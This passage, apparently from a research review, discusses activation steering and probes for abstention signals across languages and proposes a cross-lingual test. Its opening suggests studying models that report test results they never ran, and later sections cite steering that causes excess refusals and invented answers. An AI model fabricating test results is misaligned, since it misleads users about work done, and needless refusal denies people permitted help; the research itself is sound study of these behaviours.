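Invented test results would be a good place to start, because the transcript shows whether the model ran the tests and researchers don't have to guess what it believed. They could set the same coding task in English, Greek and Khmer with no way to run code, collect the responses that report test results anyway, and compare them with responses from sessions where the model did run the code. If the signal is language-independent, a probe trained on the English sessions should also separate the two groups in Greek and Khmer, with a similar rate of false alarms.

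## Steering a model towards or away from "I don't know"

Steering can show whether a signal of not knowing affects what a model does. However, nobody seems to have published a test that takes a not-knowing direction from one language and applies it to questions in another. The closest experiments either steer abstention only in English or steer something else across languages.

### Two directions for abstaining in Qwen3-4B

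Itai and colleagues compared two reasons to abstain, missing knowledge and ambiguity. Their missing-knowledge pairs replace a real name with an invented one, such as *Starlight Reverie*. Many of their ambiguity pairs drop the phrase that limits the question to one answer. For example, without "2006", the question "When did the 2006 film Casino Royale come out?" could also refer to the 1967 film. Others replace the subject with a name that several well-known things share.

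For each kind of question, they took the difference of means over 64 pairs, scaled it to a length of 1 to get $\hat r$, and added it at one layer with strength $m$. They tried strengths of ±2, ±4, ±8, ±16 and ±32, layer by layer, and tested each setting on 128 new pairs of each kind.

Steering worked mainly in the middle layers. Adding either direction there at a strength of 16 made Qwen3-4B abstain more, both on questions where it should abstain and on answerable ones. This over-abstention on answerable questions already appeared at moderate strengths. Subtracting the direction at the same strength reduced abstention, though over-abstention was already so low that it could hardly fall further. In the early layers, steering often broke the text, and at a strength of 32 more than 10% of responses collapsed in some settings. Random directions had no clear effect on abstention or over-abstention.

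One ambiguous question was when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. Without steering, the model answered 1940 and, in its reasoning, credited Senator Robert Dole, although he was a teenager that year. Adding the ambiguity direction at layer 19 made the model ask which bill the user meant. Subtracting the missing-knowledge direction made it give a date for the last no-hitter by the Eco Tough-Guys, an invented baseball team. Without steering, it had correctly replied that no such team was recognised.

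The most effective direction for ambiguity (layer 20) and the most effective direction for missing knowledge (layer 19) have a cosine similarity of 0.163. Two random directions in a 2,560-dimensional space typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so these two overlap more than random directions would, but they are far from identical. If we ignore the difference in layer, moving the hidden state 16 units along the missing-knowledge direction moves it only about 2.6 units along the ambiguity direction.

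Even so, each direction also affected answers to the other kind of question. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model less likely to abstain on invented names. Before steering, it recognised that Pineworth isn't a real country, but afterwards it named the composer of Pineworth's national anthem. Subtracting the missing-knowledge direction made it invent a name when asked for the editor of the *Canberra Times*, a question that Itai and colleagues count as ambiguous because it gives no date. That example is weaker than it looks, because the model had originally declined for lack of up-to-date information, which is a gap in its knowledge.

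The hidden states also separate questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer from answerable ones more clearly than they separate ambiguous questions from answerable ones. Itai and colleagues measured the gap between questions that call for abstention and answerable ones, relative to the spread within each group. For missing knowledge, this ratio rose in the middle layers to a peak of 1.15 at layer 23. For ambiguity, it showed no notable rise in those layers, although the direction still steered the model.

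So not knowing doesn't seem to have a single representation even in English. Models could have separate detectors for unfamiliar names and unclear questions, with both feeding a common step where the model declines to answer. The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku could be such a step, since they are active both when the assistant questions a premise and when it says it lacks information. But Itai and colleagues tested only two small models, and their missing-knowledge questions all use invented names. It's unclear whether the same direction would help with a real person whose birthplace the model can't recall.

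Work on other models also suggests that there are several signals. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) steered sparse-autoencoder features in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The features helped most when the question didn't fit the image or the answer options didn't fit the question. They helped much less when the right answer was missing from the list, and ordinary uncertainty scores did better there. In text-only tests of Qwen3.5-2B, features found on unsolvable maths problems improved abstention on other maths problems but gave a worse balance on questions that combine several facts.

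Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found a further split in Gemma 4 31B between commitment to an answer and its correctness. The model answered a multiple-choice question, then decided whether to stand by the answer or abstain. A probe on the hidden state just after the answer predicted this decision with an AUROC of about 0.94. A probe for whether the answer was right reached only about 0.66, and the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular. If other models are similar, a direction that makes a model abstain in Japanese might transfer a general reluctance to commit and very little information about what the model knows.

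### Entity features in English and Arabic

An informal experiment posted on a forum came a little closer to the multilingual question. It used Gemma 2 2B and a transcoder to compare known names with invented ones, with five known names in English and three in Arabic. In the English steering test, the author took the 4,697 features that were active in a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport but inactive in the same prompt about Michael Batkin, and activated them in the Batkin prompt. The Arabic test did the same with features from an Arabic prompt about Jordan. The table shows the probability of the next word at different multiples of the features' original activity.

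| Strength | English, "basketball" | Arabic, "ball" |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.4% | 18.7% |
| 1× | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| 2× | 12.5% | 5.2% |
| 3× | not given | 0.7% |
| 5× | 1.6% | not given |

In English, steering at double strength made "basketball" the most likely word, but the effect was gone at five times strength. In Arabic, steering already failed at double strength, where the most likely word was "against". At triple strength, it was "gegen", German for "against". But features for the Eiffel Tower still worked at double strength in Arabic, though they promoted "Dubai", Gemma's wrong answer when asked in Arabic where the tower is.

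This is weak evidence for a difference between the languages. The Arabic word for "ball" begins the names of several sports, so a higher probability for it doesn't necessarily mean the model is predicting basketball. In the Arabic prompt, the invented player is called Muhammad, so the features taken from that prompt probably include some for the name Michael. Thousands of features together also represent much besides familiarity. Turning off the Jordan features in English lowered the probability of "basketball" from 72.8% to 42.3%, but turning off the same number of random features lowered it about as much. The post gives no such comparison for boosting features.

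The experiment mostly steered each language with its own features. The one cross-language test added English Jordan features to the Arabic Jordan prompt at 5×. "Ball" remained the most likely word, but its probability fell from 42.6% to 30.4%. Jordan was already familiar to Gemma in that prompt, so the result can't show whether an English familiarity signal would make it treat an unknown Arabic name as known.

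### Probes and steering for grammar in 17 languages

A study of grammar gives much better evidence on transfer. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) studied the multilingual model XGLM-1.7B using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the verb agrees with its subject. For each of 17 languages, Rahbar trained a probe on the verb's hidden state in the middle layer. Rahbar then tested the probe's direction in the other 16 languages, measuring how well it classified sentences and how much steering with it increased the model's preference for the grammatical version.

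Probes transferred worse between languages with less similar grammar, with a correlation of −0.66 between accuracy and grammatical distance. This could mean that a shared signal fades with distance, but it could also be because probes for the more unusual languages were worse even in their own language. The Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic probes did no better than guessing in their own languages (38% to 50%), so their poor transfer isn't evidence for or against a shared signal.

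Without those four languages, the correlation weakens to −0.47. They are also four of the five most distant languages in the sample, so dropping them narrows the range of distances, which by itself weakens a correlation. Rahbar concludes that the data can't separate the two explanations.

The steering results are more encouraging. Rahbar measured the model's preference for the grammatical sentence as its log-probability minus that of the ungrammatical one. Compared with random directions of equal size, a language's own direction raised this difference by 6.21 on average. Another language's direction raised it by 2.85 on average, which multiplies the odds in favour of the grammatical sentence by about 17. The own-language figure may be too high, since those probes were trained on all of the language's data. On average, directions from all 17 languages raised the preference more than random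 ones did, including the four from probes that couldn't classify their own language.

Steering across languages also seemed to weaken with the distance between the languages. This trend has a p-value of 0.0006 if the 272 ordered pairs of languages are treated as independent, but they aren't, because each language appears in 32 pairs. With the 17 languages as the units, the p-value is 0.155. Random directions also tended to have more effect in the unusual languages, so a study that used one random baseline for all languages could mistake a language's sensitivity to any steering for transfer from another language.

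Before interpreting a probe's failures in other languages as evidence about a shared signal of not knowing, researchers need to check that the probe works in the language it was trained on. Kyriakou and colleagues' probes clearly pass this check, but Xiao and colleagues' Khmer probe barely does. Probe transfer and steering also need separate tests. In Llama-2-7B, a probe predicted birth years well from a direction that had no effect on the output, while some grammar directions affected the output even though their probes failed.

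Directions for style can also transfer between languages. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) reports that a direction from one language sometimes worked at least as well in another language as that language's own direction. In one case, Bengali gained 4.4 to 8.7 points from directions found in other languages. A language's usefulness as a source of directions was separate from how well it responded to steering, so a failure in Khmer could come from the source of the direction or from how Khmer responds to steering.

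Steering has worked less well for making a model's facts consistent across languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) tried to reduce factual disagreements between languages by changing how a 12-billion-parameter model responds to English prompts. Steering changed the model's results on a small factual benchmark, but the paper expresses doubt that the effect is broad or transferable. Adding context to the prompt was enough to bring out much of the relevant information. For a fact like Dharan's location, a better prompt may therefore be a more promising fix than steering.

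### Steering towards "easy"

Difficulty probes transfer well between languages, but the steering experiment by Lugoloobi and Russell used only English. They trained difficulty probes on 60 models but steered only one, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with strengths from −3 ("easy") to +3 ("hard"). On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, steering towards "easy" raised accuracy on problems of every predicted difficulty, while steering towards "hard" mostly lowered it.

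The reported reduction in hallucination may largely be due to the model getting stuck in repetitive loops less often. Any strong enough steering might break such a loop, and the paper doesn't compare its direction with random ones. The steered model also wrote more Python code, so steering may have changed how it approached problems. Every problem in MATH500 has an answer, so the test can't show whether the model became better at recognising problems it couldn't solve.

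Lugoloobi and colleagues later found that when a model reasons for longer, its chance of success becomes harder to read from its hidden states, but difficulty for humans stays readable. The steering direction was based on human difficulty, so it may become a worse guide to what a model doesn't know as the model improves.

### What steering changes

Adding a fixed direction can't by itself make a model better at judging which questions it can answer. Because $\hat r$ has length 1, the signal along it becomes

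$$\hat r \cdot (h + m\,\hat r) = \hat r \cdot h + m$$

Steering moves every question by the same amount, so their order stays the same. In the simplest case, this works like changing the threshold for saying "I don't know", although later layers can make the effect less regular.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B towards high or low confidence on 500 multiple-choice questions that all had a right answer. They added vectors at most 6% as long as a typical hidden state, whereas Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as a typical hidden state. These results are calculated from the abstention and accuracy rates at the two extremes of steering.

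| | Steered towards low confidence | Steered towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Answered correctly | 19.8% | 49.9% |
| Answered incorrectly | 13.7% | 43.1% |

Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Steering from one extreme to the other added about as many wrong answers as right ones. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the two extremes score almost the same, at 6 and 7 points per 100 questions. Steering along this direction clearly controls whether Gemma answers, but it does little to select the questions Gemma would answer correctly.

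Steering can sometimes improve recall, as it did in the models damaged by training on unfamiliar facts, but only for facts the model has already stored.

Steering a model towards truthfulness can easily make it abstain too often, because a refusal contains no false statement. In *IDEEA* (2026), an established method of this kind made Llama 2 7B more truthful, but refusals rose to 31% of its answers. One remedy is to steer selectively, as Hasanov and colleagues do by steering more strongly when the features linked to abstention are already active. On maths problems, this raised Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy on unanswerable questions from 71.0% to 88.2%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 71.3% to 69.2%. At those rates, the model makes more correct decisions overall if at least 11% of the questions are unanswerable.

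Selective steering could easily fail in another language. If the abstention features respond weakly in Khmer, the method will hardly steer Khmer text. Selective steering can also change text it should leave alone. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a method that corrects only the tokens that fall on the wrong side of an honesty boundary. In Llama 3.3 70B, ordinary tokens fell on the wrong side too, so the method steered harmless text and lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 16 points. A constant offset between English and Polish hidden states could likewise put ordinary Polish tokens on the wrong side of a boundary set in English.

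### The missing test

To test whether languages share a causal signal, researchers could start from the missing-knowledge pairs of Itai and colleagues. They would translate the pairs into, say, French, Japanese, Arabic and Khmer, with names in the local script, and add ordinary questions about real people and places. In each language, they would sample several answers to each ordinary question and use them to sort the questions into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

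They would then compute a direction in each source language and choose the layer and strength using separate questions in that language. The same strength value can have a small effect in one setting and a large one in another. Itai and colleagues used much smaller values for Llama 3.2 3B than for Qwen3-4B because Llama's directions were about ten times shorter before scaling. When steering across languages, it would make sense to set the strength as a percentage of the typical hidden-state length in the target language.

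In every target language, the researchers would compare the imported direction with that language's own direction and at least 20 random ones. They would count collapsed responses, refusals in the wrong language, and abstentions on both groups of questions. These invented results for an English direction in Khmer show why both error types matter.

| Steering in Khmer | Abstains when it would be wrong | Abstains when it would be right |
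|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% |
| Random directions | 11% | 4% |
| English direction, outcome A | 60% | 12% |
| English direction, outcome B | 60% | 55% |
| English direction, outcome C | 12% | 4% |

Outcome A would be good evidence that the English direction acts on something in Khmer that also separates known from unknown questions. In outcome B, the direction makes the model reluctant to answer anything. Outcome C could mean that the languages don't share the direction, or that the model never learned to decline in Khmer. Steering with Khmer's own direction would help distinguish these two explanations. If that also failed, the second would be more likely.

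Comparing the directions at one strength could still mislead, since a stronger push produces more abstentions of both kinds. The researchers should vary the strength and compare how many wrong answers each direction prevents at the same rate of over-abstention, say 5%. They should also apply the ambiguity direction to the same questions. If it worked equally well in Khmer, a general tendency to decline, shared across the languages, would probably explain the results without a shared signal of missing knowledge.

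To test whether the model normally relies on the English direction in Khmer, researchers could remove that direction while the model answers Khmer questions it usually declines. If the model then invented more answers than it does after they remove random directions, that would suggest it relies on the English direction. Five languages give 20 ordered pairs but only five independent units, so a claim about languages in general would need more languages, probably closer to Rahbar's 17.

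Computing time shouldn't be a serious obstacle. Itai and colleagues used about 1,310 GPU hours in total, but they steered throughout the network at ten strengths. If a new experiment steered at one layer, with three or four strengths per direction, most of the extra work would be checking translations and having speakers of each language confirm which responses count as "I don't know".
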